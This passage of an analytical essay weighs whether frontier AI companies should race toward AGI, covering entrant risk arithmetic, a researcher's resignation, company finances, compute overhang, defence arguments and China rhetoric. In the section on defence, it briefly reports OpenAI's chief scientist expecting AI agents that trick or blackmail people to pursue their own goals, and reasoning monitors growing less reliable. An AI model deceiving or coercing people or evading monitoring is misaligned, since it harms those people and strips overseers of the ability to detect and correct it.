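If all five companies end up equally safe, each one's risk has to fall to 4.0 percent for the total to return to 18.5 percent. That is 29 percent below the 5.6 percent each would otherwise have. The newcomer can break even much more easily if it replaces an existing company, keeping the total at four companies. The table gives the cut in risk every company would have to make for the newcomer to break even.

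| Months the newcomer takes off the timeline | If it replaces a rival | If it adds a fifth project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 23% |
| 6 | 11% | 29% |
| 12 | 21% | 37% |

Most of the risk reduction required in the last column comes from the additional project. Even with no speed-up, each company would have to cut its risk by 20 percent. This assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If one unsolved technical problem would cause all of them to fail, a fifth attempt adds less danger and the lost time matters more.

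Anthropic seems to have added a competitor to the race rather than replaced one, since OpenAI and Google kept going, though it has drawn staff and customers away from them. It also moved closer to the front than some people had expected. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic then released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. Whatever its leaders said in private, the theory encourages this drift, because a company that expects to have more influence from first place always has a reason to try for it.

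Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests a good reply to the worry about lost time. If safety researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, then bringing AGI forward in those years lost them little useful time. Losing a month in 2026 would matter far more. This reply defends Anthropic's past conduct better than its present conduct, and it covers only technical research. Legislators and voters also need time to prepare, and a month in 2023 may have been as useful to them as any other.

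### Coxon, Hubinger and "someone else would do it"

Every company in the race can argue that someone else would build AGI anyway, as OpenAI's founders did about Google, and the argument can still be correct. If four careless companies will continue whatever happens, a careful fifth has to take that as given when it decides what to do. But each company believes that it is the careful one, so its opinion of its own carefulness is very weak evidence for anyone else.

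By this reasoning, the case for continuing also gets stronger as AI looks more dangerous, because leaving it to a careless rival becomes more alarming. A company therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop. Amodei offers one in a parenthesis, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade him of this.

Jacob Coxon rejected this reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his resignation thread on X, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how high the stakes were. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate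 to the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call the safety work fake.

Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that an excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. His testimony therefore does little to show that the company has behaved badly, but it is good evidence of how people there explain their work to themselves. He left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, so he gave them up, though he kept shares in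 OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. His only defence of Anthropic in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, was that it "is trying its best". He wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Amodei later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

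So Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger and largely about Anthropic's sincerity. They disagree about whether making a sincere effort inside the race is better than staying out of it. That Anthropic is "trying its best" does not answer this question, because a company can try its best and still leave the world worse off than if it had never existed, as the perfectly safe newcomer does in the example above.

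The episode also casts doubt on the premise that people listen mainly to frontier companies. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). A similar resignation from OpenAI by the safety researcher Jan Leike in 2024 had reached 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to the senior people still at the companies who confirmed what Coxon said. On that reading, people who stayed made Coxon believable after he left. Even so, a large number of views doesn't necessarily lead to a change of policy.

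Amodei's call for a slower pace also won the support of the leaders of other large AI companies within two days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The chief executive of a small research institute would be very unlikely to get that response. But Pachocki, at OpenAI, had called for a slowdown almost a week before Amodei did, so it is unclear who influenced whom.

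### How high is the top?

Safety standards can rise across the whole industry and still be too low. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can run its race to the top on safety, and that rivals follow it in both races. If the best available practice is "still woefully inadequate", as he believes, the improvement in standards doesn't justify the added race towards superintelligence, especially since Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works from second place.

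The disagreement is about how hard a problem AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that competence and concern for the future therefore matter most. To people who think the problems are much harder than that, things look grim for every company. He grants that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

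*Anthropic and Dario's Dream*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a respected safety company may make people too comfortable by offering the public a "counter-narrative" in which gradual work and better testing will be enough, and so draw support away from those who want development to stop. Amodei's essays partly support this argument, since he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. But he now also asks for legal limits on the speed of AI progress, and legislators may take that request more seriously from someone whose company would have to obey the limits.

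Political influence is valuable only if the company uses it well. A draft AI bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than no bill. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but the head of alignment science at his company, Anthropic, says it has no plan for the hardest part. If Amodei is right, the 29 percent cut in every company's risk needed to break even in that example is modest, and a careful entrant could reduce the risk by several times as much as it added by joining. If the best practices now known would lower the risk by only a fifth, a company would fall short of break-even even if it persuaded every rival to copy them.

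## Does commercial growth buy a lead, and do leads last?

The last step in the companies' case for speed is the claim that staying at the frontier takes rapid commercial growth. They argue that sales of a model, and hopes of larger sales, attract investors. The company spends the money on compute. It uses part of the compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training, which produce a stronger model that brings in more revenue.

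If the loop works well, a company slightly in front should pull further ahead, and one that falls behind should find it increasingly hard to raise money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, which became public during 2026, show how the loop has worked so far.

### OpenAI spends first and earns later

OpenAI took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. Research and development alone cost more than OpenAI's total revenue, so sales couldn't have funded it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's operating loss at $20.92 billion, which means investors in effect covered about 62% of its costs.

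They were paying for revenue they expected later. OpenAI forecast about $36 billion in revenue for 2026, slightly more than it had spent in 2025. A simple model shows why a company like this loses so much money. Suppose it earns back each year's spending as revenue the following year, and its spending triples annually. Revenue will then cover only a third of its costs each year, even though every dollar eventually comes back. (OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in 2025.) If spending grows by only half each year, revenue covers two-thirds. So a sound business can run very large losses, but it has to spend the money a year before it learns whether the customers will come.

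OpenAI plans to continue like this until at least 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation in which the company projected revenue of $350 billion for 2030, which would require growth of about 77 percent a year. From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and to use $278 billion more cash than it generated. In February it had told investors to expect about $600 billion in spending, though that figure may have covered only compute. Partners are financing much of the construction, so OpenAI's own shortfall understates how much money depends on the forecast.

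### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and they look healthier than OpenAI's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that the company was spending $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the same six months, but nearly all of it was an accounting effect of the company's rising valuation, which made its convertible notes more expensive on paper.

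By these figures, Anthropic's customers were already paying for the compute it used, but investors were still supplying far more money. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, about 28 times the cash from operations.

The improvement in costs has also partly reversed. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third. Revenue rose 45 percent over the same period, to $16.8 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to roughly $1.70. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Over the longer run, Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

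Most of this compute does not serve paying customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, and lists a further $9.7 billion for research and future models. The quarterly figures fit better if the $9.7 billion was Anthropic's entire compute bill. Either way, serving customers took at most a quarter of the compute budget. At OpenAI, it took about half of computing capacity in 2025.

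Anthropic's existing models are very profitable to run, since serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A company that only served its existing models would have no need to hurry or raise more capital, but its customers would probably leave within a year or two as rivals released better ones. Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes toward keeping up with those rivals.

The two companies publish different data, so the figures in this table are only roughly comparable. The 2025 compute figures are estimates based on growth rates.

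| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, 2026 | about $36 billion forecast for the year | $33.1 billion in nine months |
| Compute spending, 2025 | about $17 billion | about $7 billion |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion planned for the year | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |
| Growth in compute spending | threefold a year | fourfold a year |
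| Future compute | $856 billion projected for 2026–2030 | about $540 billion to $800 billion in commitments |

OpenAI's plan for 2026 comes from Brockman's testimony, as reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Brockman also testified that $50 billion would be triple the previous year's spending.

### Why the contracts make slowing down expensive

Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments vary because journalists have counted different contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, estimates $542 billion to $567 billion, excluding $125 billion in lease payments for data centres that Anthropic will equip itself. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts, and Parekh counts about $800 billion in total. The total matters less than how much of it Anthropic could cancel. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent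 of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, and owes that money whether or not it uses the chips.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, roughly a fortieth of the spending commitments it cannot cancel. Anthropic told investors that, as a result, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," but in the same document it said it expected growth to slow.

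How much pressure the contracts put on Anthropic to grow depends heavily on when the payments fall due. Some contracts last a year and others as long as 20. If Anthropic had to pay the $441 billion in equal parts over five years, it would owe about $88 billion a year, while its annualized third-quarter revenue is $67 billion. It couldn't simply hold sales steady, because it has already bought the compute for a larger business. If the payments were spread over ten years, it would owe about $44 billion a year, which it could easily afford.

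Anthropic has some protection. It held well over $100 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. If it trained fewer new models, it could also use the spare chips to serve more customers, which would increase revenue for a while as long as demand for compute continued to exceed supply. The danger of falling behind in the race would come later, when rivals had better models and customers were free to switch, but Anthropic still owed very large payments under its contracts.

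The pressure also doesn't come mainly from shareholders. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Its co-founders control a company that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, so outside shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to speed up. Anthropic has already agreed to pay its suppliers, and that obligation doesn't depend on a shareholder vote.

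Each company's commitments also give the others a reason to commit more. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors in a letter that its computing capacity was its advantage over Anthropic. A week later Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of compute, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time and may add up to $20 billion. The deal must have taken longer than a week to negotiate, so the letter probably didn't cause it. But any investor who read both announcements would have concluded that a frontier company needs to spend on this scale.

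Lack of money has not yet stopped AI companies from scaling. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute. Investors have been willing to fund companies years ahead of revenue. That weakens one version of the case for commercial scaling, in which a company has to earn the money before it can do the research. But the company still has to persuade investors that it will earn the money, and very fast growth has been the most persuasive evidence.

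Much of the money also goes to competitors. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell their own AI products, hold stakes in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were payments to Microsoft. The leader's revenue therefore strengthens its rivals as well as itself, because it helps to pay for their data centres.

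### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI had the biggest commercial lead in the industry's short history, and it lasted about three years. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows Anthropic's revenue far below OpenAI's at the start of 2024 and nearly level by August 2026. Anthropic took in only about a third as much as OpenAI in 2025, but in the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33 billion, almost as much as OpenAI had forecast for its own revenue for the whole year.

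The change came earliest among business customers. Menlo Ventures estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in showing it gaining share, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures also suggest this shift.

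Anthropic did this with much less compute than OpenAI, which spent roughly $17 billion on compute in 2025. Anthropic's growth rate implies that it spent about $7 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. This suggests that the company with the most compute does not reliably pull ahead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's early focus on business customers, but added that the lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google was raising $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure.

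Within a few months Anthropic was struggling to keep up. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and 45 percent growth in the third was a disappointment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic did badly in those months relative to OpenAI and others. He points to users' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions that the season may have reduced demand. By November Anthropic was ahead again on at least one measure. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's newest model first.

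OpenAI's defenders could fairly reply that compute takes time to pay off. A company has to install the chips, run experiments and train a model before any customer notices, so OpenAI's compute advantage in 2025 may have shown up only with Astra. If so, the advantage was real but delayed, and a rival could still cancel it within two months.

Meta is harder to explain if money buys a lead. The company is very profitable and, as Epoch AI notes, owns an enormous stock of chips, though its AI lab doesn't get all of them. On the Artificial Analysis index, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta had also introduced a stronger version, which isn't included in this score.

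Open-weight models offer one measure of how quickly poorer companies catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best of them had been four months behind the best closed models, slightly further than in October 2025. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months. The leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one was about six months behind. The two estimates suggest that the gap has stayed at a few months for a year in which the leaders' spending grew severalfold. They don't show that it is closing, because Epoch AI and Raschka measured it differently.

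These comparisons cover only released models, so OpenAI's real lead over Moonshot may be longer than three months. A short gap also doesn't mean the follower could take the lead. A company can stay close by studying the leader's products and copying its methods, but this works only while another company is ahead.

Still, the record fits badly with Anthropic's 2023 claim to investors that the winner takes all. OpenAI's earlier lead did not shut out competitors, and Anthropic has benefited from that. The record is consistent with a more modest claim, that a company without a rich parent needs enormous sums to be among the two or three best. Staying three or four months behind them costs far less.

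### Do the gains come from compute or from better methods?

Leads may have been short partly because much of what puts a company in front is knowledge. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation these models took.

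An earlier estimate gives a sense of the size of the effect. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that better methods let developers get the same result with about a sixth of the compute each year. At that rate, a company that trains with twice as much compute as a rival has the equivalent of an extra 4.6 months of improvement in methods:

log 2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.39 years

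Ten times the compute is worth a lead of about 15 months, and better methods are worth 4.6 months. These advantages are useful but not very durable. A rival that learns the better methods can make up the 4.6 months without buying more chips.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because searching for better methods uses compute. That would explain why Anthropic trains its final models with relatively little compute but spends most of its budget on things other than serving customers.

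But using compute to make discoveries is different from using it to train a larger model, because competitors can copy a discovery but not a data centre. They can also hire someone who knows about the discovery, or make it themselves a few months later. If Kaplan is right about where the gains come from, a company that raises more money will make more discoveries, but its rivals will share many of them before long. Kaplan has an interest here, since Anthropic has had less compute than OpenAI and would like its methods to count for more. But he also has access to training records that outside estimators lack, and Anthropic could have kept quiet about the small training runs.

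### Could the next lead be permanent?

Most of the evidence that leads are short comes from a period when people did the research. In its filing, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". If AI takes over most of the work, the first company to reach that point might advance too fast for anyone to copy.

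Anthropic seems to be planning for this. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A prospectus has to warn investors of nearly everything that might go wrong, so this warning is weaker than a forecast. Still, the plan changes the goal of growth from a model so good that rivals couldn't afford to match it, as in 2023, to a research process they couldn't match.

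Whether such a lead would last depends on how soon a rival gets the same tools. If a rival three months behind gets them three months later, the gap in ability widens but the rival stays three months behind.

Now suppose the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research and the rival never gets such a tool. After a year the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival 12. With its initial three-month lead, the leader is now 15 months of progress ahead, and it gains another month every month. The two cases differ only in whether the rival can reproduce what the leader did. A leader might prevent that by keeping its best model for internal use, guarding its methods more closely, or controlling so much compute that nobody else could run the same experiments. Controlling that much compute looks difficult at present, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier companies don't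 use most of the world's AI compute.

If a company had a permanent lead of this kind, its rivals would take longer to match each new capability even as progress sped up. The delay might grow from three months to six and then to a year. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this delay, because the gap in scores can widen while the delay stays the same. If the leader also stayed ahead without more compute than its competitors, that would suggest that its own AI was responsible.

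The first of these tests showed no sign of a runaway lead by December 2026. The delay for open-weight models was about as long as it had been a year earlier, although AI was doing much more of the research at the leading companies. But a company that held back its best models could open up a long lead without changing the public comparison. An outsider could detect that lead only by measuring how quickly research advances inside the company, with and without its strongest model. METR's partly redacted October report on Anthropic attempted something close to this.

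## Is it safer to build AGI sooner?

AI companies usually say their rivals force them to move fast. Some of their leaders have also argued that building AGI sooner is safer in itself, which would be a reason to hurry even without rivals.

### The compute overhang

The best-known argument that building AGI sooner is safer appears in Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow "takeoff", the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of chips that builds up while developers hold back training and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when they resume.

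Altman did not explain why developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay replied that short timelines help only if a company is really trying to coordinate, and that ChatGPT had probably shortened timelines while making coordination worse.

A pause in training can create an overhang of unused compute. Suppose the compute available for training doubles every six months. Without a pause, a company can train a model with 1 unit of compute now and models with 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units over the next two years, studying each one before training the next. If it stops training for two years while chips keep arriving, its next run can use 16 times as much compute as its last. It could then train the 16-unit model on the original schedule, but without having tested the 2-, 4- and 8-unit models first.

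### Would the chips really pile up?

The example assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a training run could be nine times as large after two years. But the stock grew that fast because AI companies and their suppliers were buying more chips every year. Two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of 2025 had been added that year, so the size of an overhang depends mostly on how many chips are bought during the pause. The table doesn't account for chips that wear out.

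| Chip supply during a two-year pause | Compute available afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stock doubles every six months | 16 times |
| Stock triples every year, as in 2025 | 9 times |
| Deliveries stay at their 2025 level | 2.3 times |
| Deliveries fall to half that level | 1.7 times |

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong essay written in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip production and AI research, and that fewer people would enter the field. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if each generation of graphics chips is four times as good as the last and a new one appears every year, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much compute after three years. That pace looks too fast, because the two generations behind the fourfold figure came out two years apart. At that rate, the gain after three years would be about eightfold.

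The commenter has a better case if a pause covers only training. Customers would still want to use the existing models, and in 2026 they wanted more than the companies could supply. Albergotti (2026) reported in April, in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that frontier companies were worried they had bought too little compute. During a training pause, they would probably keep buying chips to serve customers, and could switch some of them to training afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, very large data centres usually take several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. A six-month pause would therefore also have little effect on the supply of chips.

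There is little historical evidence that progress jumps suddenly after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during that time, and when drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine development didn't depend on them. AI companies, by contrast, are among the main buyers of the chips they use, so chip makers would be affected if they stopped buying. However, very few of the technologies in the search went through a pause that was imposed from outside and later lifted completely, so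 it is weak evidence about what would happen after such a pause in AI.

### When an overhang would make a pause harmful

A pause isn't necessarily a mistake, even if the overhang is real. Suppose dangerous models are two years of ordinary progress away, and developers pause for two years.

- If they catch up instantly, the dangerous models arrive on the original date, and safety researchers have lost two years of work with increasingly strong models.
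- If progress resumes at double speed, the dangerous models arrive a year late and researchers get one year with the models in between.
- If progress resumes at its old speed, the dangerous models arrive two years late and researchers lose nothing.

The pause is clearly harmful only if developers catch up almost at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) expects something between instant catch-up and no catch-up, partly because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. A company that jumped straight to a run 16 times as large would probably waste some of the compute.

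In his essay, Altman did not treat the overhang as decisive either. He wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. Such a limit would create some overhang.

Altman's later plans for chips were harder to reconcile with the essay. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that an early AGI was supposed to be safer because compute would still be scarce, which would limit how quickly anyone could scale it up. The post correctly predicted that Altman would not get $7 trillion. Its author later added in a LessWrong comment that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

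Altman could reply that chips don't form an overhang if companies use them as they arrive. This answers the worry about a jump after a pause, but a large supply of chips would still make a fast takeoff easier once AI can do AI research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. People still do much of this work. Fortune (2026) reported that at OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours. Starting early may have slowed the takeoff, though nobody can check. OpenAI and its rivals have since spent so much on chips that compute is no longer as scarce as the 2023 argument required.

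### Releasing gradually and building quickly

Altman's essay also defended releasing AI in stages, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". If OpenAI releases a series of less powerful versions first, people and governments can get used to them and write rules while the stakes are fairly low, and OpenAI can find faults before a failure would be catastrophic. OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how the company came to see AGI as a continuous process and to prefer learning from systems in use.

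This is a good argument against building in secret for years and then releasing something enormously powerful. It doesn't show that capabilities should rise quickly, because faster development gives people less time to adapt. Suppose a company releases a new model each time its models' ability doubles. If a doubling takes a year, schools and courts have a year to adjust to each model. If it takes three months, the steps are just as small, but schools and courts have only three months to adjust to each one.

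A company can also release a finished model gradually without training a stronger one. It might start with a few thousand testers, move on to businesses and then the public, and only later let the model send emails or spend money. If it instead trains much stronger models and keeps them private, the public gets used to AI that is weaker than what the company's own researchers already have.

*Cruxes for overhang* distinguishes stopping training from stopping deployment. Society mostly needs models to be widely used to prepare for AGI, although alarming demonstrations can also help. Safety researchers can get much of what they need from private access to a model. Neither group needs a company to train the next model as soon as possible.

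Releases do speed up training indirectly, by bringing in revenue and provoking rivals, as ChatGPT provoked Google. In his essay, Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits, and said OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. He did not say how anyone would recognise that point. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to handle climate change superbly at some unspecified later date. Profits may incline even an honest company to wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. The comparison is a bit harsh, because using a chatbot teaches people something about AI, while burning oil does little to prepare anyone for a hotter climate. But OpenAI did leave itself to judge when its own products were making the race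 too dangerous.

### Defence against other AI

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks defence is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he sees only "a narrow window" for using the best available ones to secure critical systems. He expects worse threats later, including engineered pathogens and AI agents that pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Defenders would then need strong, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection.

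Some of this work can begin without a stronger model. To secure hospitals and power grids with the best available AI, the people who run them need access to it and time to make repairs.

For future threats, the defenders' head start matters more than the speed of the whole field. Suppose a new model can find weaknesses that take six months to repair, and attackers get an equally good model after three. The defenders are then exposed for three months. If such an advance comes every six months, they are exposed half the time. If every developer moves twice as fast, the advances come every three months and the defenders are always exposed. The best argument for Pachocki's view is that a stronger defensive model might shorten the repairs enough to make up for this. Otherwise, giving defenders early access or making it harder for attackers to catch up would help more.

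The defensive AI also has to be trustworthy. OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. A stronger model that its developer can't monitor might be another threat to defend against.

A September commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu calls Pachocki's case a standard arms-race argument. It argues that if a company says it must be fastest and everyone should slow down, only the first part will ever happen. The writer wants China to keep its own pace, and so has a reason to discredit American calls for restraint. The commentary acknowledges Pachocki's warning that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", but says this leaves the contradiction unresolved. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the slowdown is compulsory, because a company can keep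 racing while no rule exists and still want one that binds everybody. Pachocki writes that no company can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and wants developers to be required to meet safety standards before continuing.

But Pachocki doesn't say how much defensive capability would be enough. Without a limit, each new model creates a threat that justifies building the next one. A company that took the defensive argument seriously could at least show that defenders got its strongest models first and that much of its new compute went to defense.

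### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei still thinks that proposal "made little sense", because researchers could learn little from the models of the time. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objected that during a pause researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker ones. But Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

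Amodei is right that a pause adds time only at the level of capability where it happens. A six-month pause in 2023 would have meant six more months with GPT-4, and no extra time with the models of 2026. Delay also harms people who need treatments that don't exist yet. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Supporters of a pause wanted time for more than alignment experiments, though. The open letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to agree on shared safety rules and independent audits, and work with governments on regulation. Amodei's own plan from September 2026 depends on much of this. It calls for embedded evaluators, who still have no settled standards, and for coordination between companies, which he says is legally difficult and will need government support. Lawyers and officials could have started on these problems in 2023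 without a stronger model, though it is doubtful that they would have finished much in six months.

A pause would also have cost far less then. Anthropic now spends several times as much on compute in a month as it did in all of 2023, and it has signed long contracts that it can't cancel. A month of delay is therefore much harder to get today, though it may be worth much more to safety researchers.

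Waiting for the most useful moment to slow down requires knowing roughly when it will come. In September Amodei said he "didn't appreciate" how fast AI would progress, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Someone who expects to misjudge the speed has a reason to slow down before it seems necessary. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping too much would do only a tiny amount of harm compared with stopping too little, and thinks people are unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. AI Impacts' work on overhangs gives some reason to doubt the claim about restarting, since temporary bans often last longer than planned and usually leave stricter rules behind when they end.

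The value of an early pause also depends on how much time alignment needs. If a year or two with strong models would be enough, Amodei's preference for saving the delay until now is sensible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping safety researchers. On that estimate, developers could not have done all the necessary work just before superintelligence, and anything they learned from weaker models in 2023 would have been useful.

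## Does competition with China justify moving fast?

American AI companies compete mainly with one another for customers. But they often cite the rivalry with China when they ask the US government for public money, lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres.

### What the companies ask for

In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells the story and describes OpenAI's submission for the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal it made, including more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training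 data.

Others have cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements with a similar message. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

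Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on chip exports. Each position suits the company that holds it, which is a reason to check the argument against evidence from people with less to gain, though it doesn't make either position wrong.

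### The case for getting there first

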